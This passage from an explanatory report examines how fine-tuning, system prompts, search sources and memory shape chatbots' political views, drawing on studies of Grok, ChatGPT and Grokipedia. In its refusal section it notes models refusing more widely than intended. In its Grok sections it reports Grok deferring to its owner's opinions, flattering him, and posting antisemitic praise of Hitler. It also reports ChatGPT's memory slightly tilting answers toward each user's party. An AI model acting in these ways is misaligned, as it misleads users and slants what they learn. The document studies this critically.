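Loss of variety across answers would matter less if each answer contained more views, which can happen under the reward formula. Suppose the pretrained model gives an answer covering both sides of assisted dying only 2 percent of the time, and 70 percent of raters prefer that answer to either one-sided answer. If raters are evenly divided between the one-sided answers and β is 0.1, the two-sided answer's share rises from 2 to about 99 percent. Repeated answers would then be almost identical, reducing distributional pluralism, but each would include both sides, increasing Overton pluralism.

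In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), Lake, Choi and Durrett compared the pretrained Llama 2 with its chat version, taking five answers from each to 434 short questions on disputed subjects. The chat version's answers were more alike, but they were also much longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37. A language model sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" (for answers that gave both sides) and "other". Most of the pretrained model's answers were "yes" or "no", while most of the chat version's were "both".

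Lake and colleagues also checked what the chat version had left out, using a smaller set of open-ended questions. When the pretrained model's answer contained material missing from the chat version's, the pretrained model's answer was usually unhelpful. They concluded that most of the apparent loss came from removing poor content and gathering several views into one reply. Sorensen and colleagues had not tested this possibility.

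The finding usefully corrects the idea that fine-tuning simply deletes opinions, but it has limits. A 412-word answer can easily cover what a weak 37-word answer says. The test could not detect views that the pretrained model also lacked. "Both" is also not always a good answer. One question was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and presenting two sides of that question is false balance. The researchers used only English questions and tested only models with at most 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by today's standards.

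Later studies suggest that gathering views into one answer makes up for only part of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues found that the range of correct answers did narrow, though on tasks unlike Lake's. The models in OvertonBench had all been extensively fine-tuned, but for most viewpoints, their answers still didn't satisfy the people who held them. A chatbot can present "both sides" and still omit the views of the disability campaigners and the reluctant doctors. Some researchers now deliberately train models to cover more viewpoints, as in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026).

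### Which subjects drop out

*Narrowing the Horizon* identifies which climate policy ideas models stop mentioning after fine-tuning, something a general measure of variety doesn't show. The study compared pretrained and fine-tuned models from eight families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It gave each model 64 versions of a request for the best way to deal with climate change, ran each version 50 times, and sorted the proposed solutions into 48 topics.

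Renewable energy appeared far more often in answers from fine-tuned models than in those from pretrained models, while nuclear energy, social and political change, and alternative economic systems appeared less often. One pretrained version of Gemma 2 gave an answer about transforming society, based on the idea that climate change is also a matter of social and economic justice. The fine-tuned version's answer was to use renewable energy and carbon capture.

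The researchers describe renewable energy as almost 45 times more likely to appear in the large fine-tuned models than in the small pretrained ones. That figure is a ratio of odds, and the probability rises by a much smaller factor. If a pretrained model mentioned renewables in 10 percent of its answers, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 44.7 gives a probability of about 83 percent, which is still a very large increase, to roughly eight times the original probability.

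A second test, on poverty and homelessness, had similar results. Fine-tuning made models more likely to propose retraining workers and a universal basic income, and less likely to propose changes to the rules for landlords or pensions. These shifts don't follow party lines. Nuclear power is more popular on the right and alternatives to capitalism on the left, yet fine-tuned models mentioned both less often. A test of left-right slant could miss this narrowing because the losses on the two sides might cancel out.

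The wording of the requests probably increased the effect. Many asked for a single "concrete" solution in one sentence. That favours technical measures over social change and leaves no room to gather several views in the way Lake and colleagues observed. The study shows which idea a model puts first, and a longer answer might include some of the others.

The researchers also tested small, fast commercial models, including Claude Haiku, GPT-5-Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast. They had no pretrained versions of these to compare, but the commercial models mostly favoured and neglected the same topics as the open ones, though they mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often. A user who switched between these products would rarely read about alternative economic systems unless they asked.

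### Training a model toward one side

So far, the narrowing has been a by-product of fine-tuning, but a provider could also use fine-tuning to shift a model's views deliberately. Dierking and colleagues tested this with everyday dilemmas that offer two reasonable actions, each reflecting a different cultural value, such as individual freedom or loyalty to a group. For each of six pairs of values, they trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one side and separate copies to choose the other.

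The test used questions left out of training: all those about work and family, and a third of those on each of the other five subjects. Before finishing a first pass through the training questions, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions. This happened in both directions and for all six pairs, even when a model had originally leaned the other way. The shift also carried over to work and family, and to answers the models wrote in their own words, although the training used only multiple-choice questions.

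As a side effect, training reduced the models' steerable pluralism, meaning their ability to answer from either side when asked. They could usually do this before training, but as it went on they increasingly gave the trained answer whatever the instruction. A weaker penalty for straying from the original model made the loss worse, as expected from the reward formula. The decline came later in free writing, where some models could still argue for the other side after they had stopped choosing it in the multiple-choice test.

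The researchers then checked whether the models were refusing or could no longer identify which answer belonged to which side. They gave a model a description of one value and asked which of two actions expressed it. The models lost this ability at about the same rate as the ability to follow instructions, and refusals explained only a small share of the failures. A little extra training on recognising the two sides raised both abilities in Llama from near zero to more than 90 percent, while its usual answers stayed mostly on the trained side. The two tasks have similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice on a closely related question.

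If the same thing happened on assisted dying, a chatbot trained to favour patient choice would recommend it by default and also become worse at giving the Catholic view to users who asked for it, who might not realise that the version they received was poor. But this experiment used a much more one-sided training signal than ordinary products receive. Commercial chatbots seem to have kept most of their ability to present other views on request, as Grok did in the Swedish study.

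Dierking and colleagues mainly tested cultural values, though they also ran a smaller version of the experiment with Pew survey questions on which majorities of two demographic groups disagreed. David Rozado's 2024 study, *The political preferences of LLMs*, tested political positions directly. He fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 on tens of thousands of short texts from either left-leaning or right-leaning sources, a tiny amount compared with pretraining, and the models' scores on political quizzes moved in the intended direction. Quizzes are a weak measure, so these scores alone don't show how the models would write about politics in ordinary use.

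Together the two studies show that a controller could shift a model's views cheaply, but not that a large provider has done so. An owner who wants a partisan chatbot, as Gab did with Arya, can also use instructions in a system prompt. But fine-tuning leaves less for outsiders to find, because it changes the model itself and adds no written instructions that could leak.

### Refusals

Providers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to decline certain requests, by including sample answers that decline them or by giving declining a higher reward than answering. OpenAI (2025) says in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, that a model should follow instructions except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a safer, partial answer.

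Because a model learns to refuse from examples, it may refuse more widely than the provider meant. If it is trained on examples of refusing to discuss ways of ending a life, it may also refuse questions about the law on assisted dying. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges the general problem that a model can behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons and then do something unintended in a new situation.

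Lecturing is a milder form of refusal. In one example in the Spec, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and a good answer provides it without first making the user consider the ethics of the business. On a contested topic, a chatbot that answers one side's requests directly but adds a warning to the other's is slanted, even if it never refuses.

Refusals can be deliberate too. When a company releases its model for others to modify, further fine-tuning can undo some of them, as Perplexity did with its retrained version of DeepSeek. Users of a closed model can't do this. American products have moved toward fewer refusals since 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, promised "intellectual freedom" and encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions, as long as the model did not promote an agenda.

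### Written rules on contested topics

A provider can turn written rules into rewards by having a language model, rather than a human rater, choose which of two answers fits the rules better, and then training on those choices. A change in the wording of one document can then affect millions of comparisons. The people who write the document therefore have more influence than any individual rater, but outsiders can read and criticise it if the provider publishes it.

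Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, which it uses in training. The constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people with very different beliefs. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral words and avoid volunteering its opinion on divisive issues. If a user asks, it should be able to make the strongest case for a position in terms its supporters would recognise. The constitution limits this reticence to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people won't like it.

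OpenAI's rules are broadly similar. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the relevant rules from the February 2025 version, including assuming "an objective point of view" and presenting perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Under the October 2025 version, models should describe significant views fairly and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence. OpenAI revised the Spec again in August 2026. The summary in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises but no change to the rule on objectivity.

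Giving views attention in proportion to their acceptance helps prevent false balance, but it also leaves less space for minority views. For example, a small religious group's objection to assisted dying would get less space than the majority's view, however strongly its members felt about it. Because a single model serves many countries, the rule also depends on whose acceptance counts.

In both companies' rules, objectivity or balance is a default that someone can override. OpenAI says only an explicit instruction should override it, which would rule out a gradual shift toward whatever the user seems to believe. It has also promised never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise does not cover other companies that build on its models, and they may choose a point of view within the Spec's safety limits.

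A small group at Anthropic wrote Anthropic's constitution, with the philosopher Amanda Askell as the main author, and asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. Any OpenAI employee can comment on OpenAI's Spec or propose a change. Dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI also collects public feedback, and it ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people before the February 2025 version. Each company decided whom to ask and which suggestions to accept. Having many internal approvers would make it harder for one person to insert a political rule unnoticed, but this description of OpenAI's process comes from the company itself.

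Publishing a rule does not ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI says it writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and that its models don't yet fully match it. The similarity between the two companies' rules could make their products more alike.

Written rules also leave many value judgements open. Anthropic tested twelve models from four companies on dilemmas that forced a choice between two values the rules did not clearly rank. In one, an internet provider asks whether it should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities, which sets social equity against business success. A rule requiring balance does not determine what the model should recommend, so its advice will depend largely on what it learned from its training text, the sample answers and the raters.

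## How owners change a finished chatbot through instructions, sources and settings

Once a provider finishes training a model, its parameters stay fixed, but its answers can still change a great deal. A chatbot builds each reply from the text it receives, and the user types only part of that text. The provider can add standing instructions, pages from a web search and notes on the user:

probability of an answer = *p*θ(answer | instructions, search results, notes on the user, conversation)

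Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the vertical bar means "given". Pretraining and fine-tuning set θ. Everything to the right of the bar is ordinary text, so an owner who controls that text can change the answers without training anything.

### Whose instructions come first

Instructions from different people can conflict. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe a "prompt stack" with three main levels of authority. The provider sets baseline rules that nobody else can override, such as a ban on certain dangerous content. The deployer, a company that builds its own product on the model, can add instructions within those rules. The user's requests and saved preferences have the lowest priority. If a deployer tells the model to avoid real public figures and a student asks for an essay on Taylor Swift, the model should refuse.

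A hospital chain could tell its patient chatbot to discuss only palliative care when asked about assisted dying, a contested topic. A patient who asked about the case for assisted dying might then get a polite change of subject and never learn why. Neumann and colleagues point out that the people at each level often can't see the instructions others have written.

This ranking is less secure than the permissions on an office computer. The model receives all the instructions as text, and the provider trains it to prioritize some of them, so it can get the priorities wrong. With Grok, xAI is both the provider and the main deployer. Elon Musk controls xAI, now part of his company SpaceX, so no independent company stands between the owner's wishes and the user.

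An edit to a system prompt can take effect within hours because the provider's servers place the new text before each conversation, and nobody has to collect examples, hire raters or run a training job. This speed can be useful. In August 2024, after Grok gave false information about ballot deadlines, several states' chief election officials complained, and xAI changed Grok to send users with election questions to the government site vote.gov.

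It is hard to predict how editing a system prompt will change a chatbot's answers. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and found contradictory claims. Some researchers reported that stating values explicitly made answers safer or less biased. Others found that models follow familiar values such as helpfulness more reliably than values a user defines, or that a system prompt can itself add bias. Using "must" instead of "should" can also affect the answers. Some governments have begun to require or encourage providers to disclose their prompts.

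### What happened to Grok

Grok has the best-documented history of such changes, partly because Musk complains publicly about its answers and because xAI now publishes many of its prompts. The table lists an instruction as the cause of an episode only where xAI acknowledged one or the prompt became public.

| Date | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The prompt told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | Instruction |
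| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions | Instruction |
| Early July 2025 | Answers moved right, and Grok then posted antisemitic remarks | Instruction |
| July 2025 | Grok looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions | Unknown; xAI blamed the model's own reasoning |
| July 2025 | Grok gave a new answer on the greatest threat to Western civilisation | Unknown, possibly an instruction |
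| November 2025 | Grok praised Musk extravagantly, ranking him "the world's top human" | Unknown |
| August 2026 | Grok supported several conservative Swedish proposals more than its rivals did | Unknown |
| October 2026 | Grok mostly chose Republicans when researchers forced it to pick a candidate | Unknown |

Fine-tuning may be missing from the last column only because it leaves no written instructions that could leak.

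Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's engineering lead, said that an employee had added the February line without approval and that the company's code review had missed it. The review failed again in May, when for part of a day Grok answered questions on all sorts of subjects with remarks about the supposed genocide of white South Africans, a conspiracy theory that Musk has helped to spread. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised stricter reviews and began publishing its prompts, but did not name the person responsible. The episode proves that one person with access could change what a mass audience read, but not that Musk asked for the change.

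In June, after a user objected that Grok's answers were too progressive, Musk, its owner, accused it of "parroting legacy media". In July, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The New York Times reported that Grok's answers moved to the right. When asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok replied before the change that it could not say without more data, and afterwards that the left had been.

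Within days, Grok was also praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line about political incorrectness. In an apology on 12 July, it blamed a separate update, active for 16 hours, to the code that supplied the bot's instructions, and said the underlying model was not at fault. According to xAI, old instructions had made Grok copy the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Three days later xAI restored the deleted line, so it evidently didn't think the line was the whole problem. Musk had wanted less progressive answers, but nothing suggests that anyone at xAI wanted praise of Hitler.

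Grok may have searched for Musk's opinions without being instructed to. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) credits the researcher Simon Willison with discovering the behaviour. Users saw Grok search Musk's posts before it answered questions on abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, so it looked for the views of its company and owner. The company added an instruction that answers should come from "independent analysis". If xAI is right, an owner's views can influence a chatbot merely because the model can identify its owner.

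Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation is the clearest case of a chatbot's reply changing after its owner objected. According to the Brookings analysis *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Grok first told a user that the threat was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic" response and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version of Grok named low birth rates, one of Musk's longstanding concerns.

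Brookings considers fine-tuning the most likely explanation for Grok's rightward movement. A new instruction seems at least as likely for a change made overnight, and xAI edited Grok's prompt repeatedly that month. On 11 July, for example, xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and the Times reported a further shift to the right. But no one has confirmed either explanation for the answer on Western civilisation.

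The Times also put the same political questions to the versions of Grok released in May and July. More than half the answers moved to the right, particularly those on government and the economy. Repeating the same questions gives better evidence than a few striking screenshots, but it still can't fully separate the effect of the new instructions from that of other changes between the versions. xAI had released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July.

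### Grok's choices in the 2026 elections

The evidence from 2026 covers Grok's answers in more detail but their causes in less. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the results of a test by the research group Convovo. On 21 October, the group asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American congressional and governors' races. It asked about each race three times, with web search on, and told the models to name one candidate without hedging.

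| Result | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Picks from the two main parties | 1,038 | 1,111 |
| Share of those picks for Republicans | 91.7% | 2.6% |
| Share of those picks for Democrats | 8.3% | 97.4% |

As with the quizzes, a forced choice can make a slight preference look like a strong one. The researchers also told the models not to hedge, which overrode the caution that ordinary users see. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question.

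Convovo then switched search off and listed each race's candidates with their parties. Grok now refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 43. Because Convovo changed two things at once, it is unclear whether the missing search results or the list of names made Grok refuse more often. The same model could look strongly Republican or refuse in most races, depending on its settings.

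The researchers wrote no system prompt, yet each request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens that they could not read or remove. The hidden text might include political guidance, or it might only explain how to use the search tool. As long as users can't read it, they can't know all the instructions a model is given, even if its other prompts are published.

An owner can even replace the model behind a product. In October, Musk said that Grok Bot, a service that carries out tasks for users, would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). He presented this as a way to get the best results, and there is no sign of a political motive. But such changes mean that a product's brand name doesn't reliably show which company's training shaped an answer.

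### How precisely can an owner steer?

In late 2025, Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, the Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew Research quiz that sorts Americans into groups ranging from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". Five of the chatbots were mainstream products (ChatGPT, Claude, Llama, Gemini and Grok). The others were Arya, from the social network Gab, and Truth Search, from Donald Trump's network Truth Social. The researchers asked each question three times in fresh chats and entered the most common answer. If a chatbot refused to answer, they pressed it up to five times.

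On the Political Compass Test, Grok had moved clearly to the right since David Rozado tested an earlier version, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings takes the difference as a sign that particular responses are hard to modify. That may be right, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Grok could have started well to the left, moved a long way right and still been left of centre when it took the Pew quiz. The quizzes also cover different subjects, and such tests are generally weak.

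With Arya, Gab got much closer to what it presumably wanted. The chatbot gave conservative answers to almost every question and landed in Pew's most right-wing group. Asked to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, most chatbots refused or gave both 50, but Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. Its answers were unstable, though, and 34 of 80 (42.5 percent) changed when the researchers repeated the questions. Arya also sometimes garbled its reply into phrases such as "agreeStrongly". Brookings attributes the conservatism to fine-tuning, but instructions in a system prompt could produce similar answers, and quiz results aren't enough to determine which was responsible.

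When a chatbot's answers are unstable, the view a user gets depends partly on luck. A single answer from Arya could make its position look more stable than it is. Repeated answers vary, which in a sense adds distributional pluralism, but there is no reason to think the variation matches the spread of opinion in any population.

By November 2025, months of edits and public complaints from Grok's owner had not made it reliably conservative. That month, PJ Media (2025), a conservative website, complained that Grok had recommended voting for every Democrat on a sample ballot from Virginia. When the site's writer showed Grok part of a Californian ballot, it advised voting for a redistricting measure backed by the state's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom. A few screenshots can't show how often Grok gave such answers.

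Instructions are difficult to use partly because they rely on habits the model already has. A phrase such as "politically incorrect" covers jokes, unpopular findings and racial abuse, and the model interprets it using its training text. Some of the model's habits may also come from a rival's model. In 2026 Musk admitted that xAI had trained Grok partly on the output of OpenAI's models. Readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study had rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning.

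Careful fine-tuning can be more consistent. When Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of a pair of cultural values, the models chose that side on nearly all the test questions. Grok's erratic course in 2025 may therefore reflect hurried edits more than the limits of the technology. The evidence so far suggests that an owner can quickly replace a particular answer and shift the general direction of a chatbot's answers, but with a real risk of unwanted changes elsewhere. Convovo's figures from 2026 could mean that xAI has become better at making such changes, but nobody gave the older versions of Grok the same test.

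### Choosing what the chatbot reads

An owner who controls a chatbot's web search can decide whether the search includes posts from the owner's social network. Choices about sources could shift the chatbot's answers without any political instruction, and the links would make those answers look well supported.

An attempt to control Truth Search's answers through its sources seems to have had little effect. The service relies on Perplexity, an AI search company that normally draws on a wide range of websites, but Brookings found that Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative. It still scored left of centre on both dimensions of the Political Compass Test, and Pew's quiz classified it as "outsider left".

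The articles Truth Search cited often had little to do with the question. When the researchers asked about public funding for independent broadcasters, it cited one article on public broadcasting and others on subjects such as the Chinese Communist Party. If the sources don't address the question, the model has to answer from its training. Conservative sources might have had more effect on answers about current events, for which the search would have found relevant articles. As Truth Search shows, readers can learn less about an answer's slant from its list of links than they might assume.

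Adding sources can also shift answers in an unexpected direction. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI invented profiles of Japanese voters and asked which of eleven parties each voter should support. They varied the voters' gender, region and policy views, producing 36,300 observations. One of the models was a version of Grok limited to ordinary web search. Stanford APARC, the university's Asia-Pacific research center, reports that adding search of Musk's network X strengthened left-leaning recommendations, although the American evidence might suggest that posts from X would pull answers to the right.

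The two researchers also found that a model could classify the website of *Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, as news media. They see this as more than a labelling mistake, because the material the model reads doesn't clearly separate party communication from journalism. A party with a free news site can therefore gain the same advantage as state media when commercial newspapers block automated readers.

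Grok has not always relied on X, its owner's network. xAI advertised it as a source of news "exclusively from X", but Reuters Institute's *Grok’s responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate* found that it drew heavily on media sources. On other subjects, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue reported in October 2025 that Grok often repeated pro-Kremlin narratives and cited X posts by journalists from the Russian state broadcaster RT.

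### Grokipedia

Musk has also created a source for chatbots to read. On 27 October 2025 his company launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he calls "woke". It opened with more than 800,000 articles and had over 5.6 million by early 2026. Some articles are near copies of Wikipedia's, and Grok wrote or rewrote others. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok, a single model under one owner, accepts or rejects them. Wikipedia instead lets volunteers with different politics argue over a sentence until they find wording that most of them accept.

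Grok also suggests changes. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that Grok's suggestions began to outnumber those from people in December 2025 and eventually made up more than three-quarters of the total. The editing almost entirely stopped in the spring and resumed in September 2026.

Several reviewers have found that Grokipedia promotes right-wing positions and Musk's own views. *The Atlantic* noted that one article treated the white genocide conspiracy theory as a real event, and *The Verge* found articles that treated a link between vaccines and autism as credible. One academic analysis found 42 citations of the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, though sources of such low quality made up a small share of the total. The vaccine claims are factual errors, but on contested topics Grokipedia might still add a viewpoint that Wikipedia underplays, and its supporters welcomed it for that reason.

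Grokipedia may have few direct readers, but it can reach many more people through other companies' chatbots. Daily US visits peaked above 460,000 the day after its launch and fell to about 35,000 within two weeks, although its search traffic later rose and collapsed again. In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 frequently cited Grokipedia. *The Verge* found that Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, and Google's Gemini and AI search summaries used it too, mainly for obscure factual questions.

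When rival chatbots cite Grokipedia, one owner's text could influence answers from competing products, and people who avoid Grok might still read its output. The reports show that rival chatbots cited the site, but not that they adopted its slant. Grokipedia also dropped sharply in Google's results in early February 2026, so a rival that controls a search engine can limit the site's reach. If providers train models on Grokipedia's articles, its influence could last longer, since changing a search ranking would no longer remove it.

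### What ChatGPT remembers about a voter

Memory gives a chatbot different text to work from for different users, even when they type the same question. ChatGPT can also infer things about users that they never asked it to remember. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested how ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, a setting for standing preferences, changed its answers for invented users with different politics. *AI Pandering*, an audit from March 2026, also used invented users to examine whether ChatGPT and Grok carry a user's apparent ideology into later conversations on other subjects. Tests with invented users can show how memory works, but these users may state their political views more plainly than real people do.

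*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit of ChatGPT through the real accounts of 160 American users. It ran from 31 October to 3 November, just before the midterm elections. The participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They first told the researchers about their party, ideology and voting plans. The researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT, though it may have inferred some of it from past conversations.

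Each participant installed a browser extension that put the same kinds of election question to ChatGPT through their own account. The questions included where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption, how tariffs had affected the country, and whom to support in Texas given that the user cared most about the cost of living. The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Participants could read the answers and hide anything private before sharing them.

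Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They did not know whether memory had been on. ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes, so the researchers needed to subtract this ordinary variation:

effect of memory = average gap between an "on" and an "off" answer − average gap between two "off" answers

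The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. That average could mean that one answer in ten moved by a full point and the rest didn't change, or that many answers moved slightly.

This calculation detects a difference in slant but not its direction. In a second comparison, memory moved answers toward the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, so Democrats got slightly more Democratic answers and Republicans slightly more Republican ones. This result was statistically significant by the usual standard, though the evidence was weaker than for the first.

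The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised, so to notice it, a user would have to compare their answer with one from the account of someone who supports the other party.

The effect measured in the audit is much smaller than the shift in quiz answers that Törnberg and Schimmel found when a user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but forced quiz answers after an explicit statement probably don't show well how memory affects answers in everyday use. The Princeton result also fits Mundada and colleagues' finding that answers covered fewer opposing views when users revealed their beliefs.

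Small shifts could still matter if they affect the answers to every political question that hundreds of millions of people ask. They could also grow as chatbots keep more detailed notes about users. But the audit measured the answers, not whether they changed anyone's mind, and it found no evidence that OpenAI designed memory to favour users' parties. A system designed to make answers relevant to each person could produce this pattern without any political aim.

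*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) describes its analysis as preliminary. An earlier version, published on 10 November, described differences in the sources ChatGPT cited, but the version published eight days later found no substantial differences in sources or tone. The judges could also share a bias, or guess a user's politics from personal details in an answer, and 160 people in five states can't represent all users.

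Even so, the audit begins to fill a gap in the research. CJR, a journalism magazine, had written that no study had directly tested how personalisation affects the news chatbots present. The comparison may understate the effect of personal data, because with memory off, ChatGPT often still has access to a user's full name, approximate location and usage history.

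## Whether competing chatbots differ, and how far a shared lean moves opinion

Someone who gets a one-sided answer on assisted dying can ask a rival chatbot. Competing products together give the public more viewpoints than any one of them offers, unless they all leave out the same ones.

Algorithmic monoculture means that separate organisations rely on systems that behave alike. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a disease that kills one plant can spread through a whole field of the same crop. Chatbot providers could end up with similar products without any agreement between them, because they share web text, training methods, a small pool of researchers and sometimes one another's output.

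### What eight chatbots cover together

OvertonBench, in which Americans rated how well eight models represented their own opinions, gives a rough idea of the overlap. Each model covered 39 percent of the viewpoints on average and missed the other 61 percent. Suppose that every viewpoint was equally easy to cover and that the models succeeded or failed independently. The chance that all eight missed a given viewpoint would be 0.61 multiplied by itself eight times, so

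share covered by at least one model = 1 − 0.61⁸ ≈ 0.98

Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured a combined coverage of 68.7 percent for the eight models. Eight identical models would have covered only 39 percent, so the differences between competing models did add coverage. But the eight covered only as much as between two and three independent models would have, since two would cover 63 percent (1 − 0.61²) and three would cover 77 percent (1 − 0.61³).

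Shared training need not explain the whole gap, because some viewpoints are harder for any model to represent. Suppose that no model can satisfy the people who hold 30 percent of the viewpoints, and that each model independently covers 56 percent of the rest. Each model's coverage is then 0.7 × 0.56, or 39 percent, and together the eight cover

0.7 × (1 − 0.44⁸) ≈ 0.70

That almost matches the measured figure, although the models in this example have no overlap beyond the viewpoints that defeat them all.

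A viewpoint might be hard to cover for several reasons. Some of the groups in OvertonBench probably contain only one or two people, whose opinion may be too unusual for a general answer to include. The same participants also rated all eight answers, so a strict rater who seldom gave a 4 would have lowered every model's coverage. Shared training could also make a viewpoint hard to cover, if the text that all the providers collect rarely mentions it. To separate these causes, researchers could ask eight people to write answers and have the same participants rate them. If the human answers together also covered about 69 percent, monoculture would look much less important.

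Even the 69 percent applies only to someone who reads all eight answers. A person who uses a single chatbot gets about 39 percent on average. Many people may be in that position, since ChatGPT accounts for most chatbot sessions by some counts.

### How similar the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) directly compared the answers of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, putting each request to each model 50 times. A program converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then scored pairs of answers from near 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for the same meaning. The average score for answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by competing companies in different countries, scored 0.81. Asked to describe some iPhone cases, both models used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with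 our".

These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. Answers to different requests score only about 0.1, but they are a poor baseline because any two sensible answers to the same request share a subject and some vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) picked out pairs of answers from Jiang's data that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs typically scored between 0.70 and 0.72. The least similar pairs of models in Jiang's study were therefore about as similar as answers with different ideas.

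Some of the sameness remains under this stricter test. In Jiang's data, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 percent of the 750 answers compared it to a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team had a usable set of human answers, so we don't know whether people would have been more original.

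Jiang and colleagues also identified the 50 most similar answers to each request among all 1,250, and these came from about eight models on average. If every model had an entirely distinct style, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that about 22 models would appear if the models were interchangeable. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models overlap but remain partly distinct.

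More than half of the requests in the larger collection that Jiang and colleagues drew on were for creative writing, and two companies' chatbots can write the same slogan without sharing a view on any contested issue. IssueBench is better evidence for politics. Its ten models leaned the same way on almost every issue, apart from some about China. Jiang and colleagues leave open the cause of the similarity they found, but suggest shared data or text written by other models.

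### Differences between countries and companies

Models from different parts of the world differ more clearly. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 3,991 politically relevant people, most of them politicians, soldiers, activists and writers. Their 2024 preprint of the same title describes the method. Without mentioning politics or opinions, they asked each model to tell them about a person, such as the American whistleblower Edward Snowden. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how favourably the writer seemed to view that person. They repeated this in each of the six official United Nations languages that the model supported.

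The researchers had labelled each person with political causes, so they could compare which causes the models favoured. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arab countries were relatively unfavourable to them. The language of the question affected the answers too, so the researchers also compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

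Buyl and colleagues also found differences between models from the same country. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people who supported progressive causes, and xAI's Grok to those who stressed national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's to Gemini. In China, Baidu's model was closer to the government's preferences than Alibaba's, perhaps because Baidu sells mainly to Chinese users.

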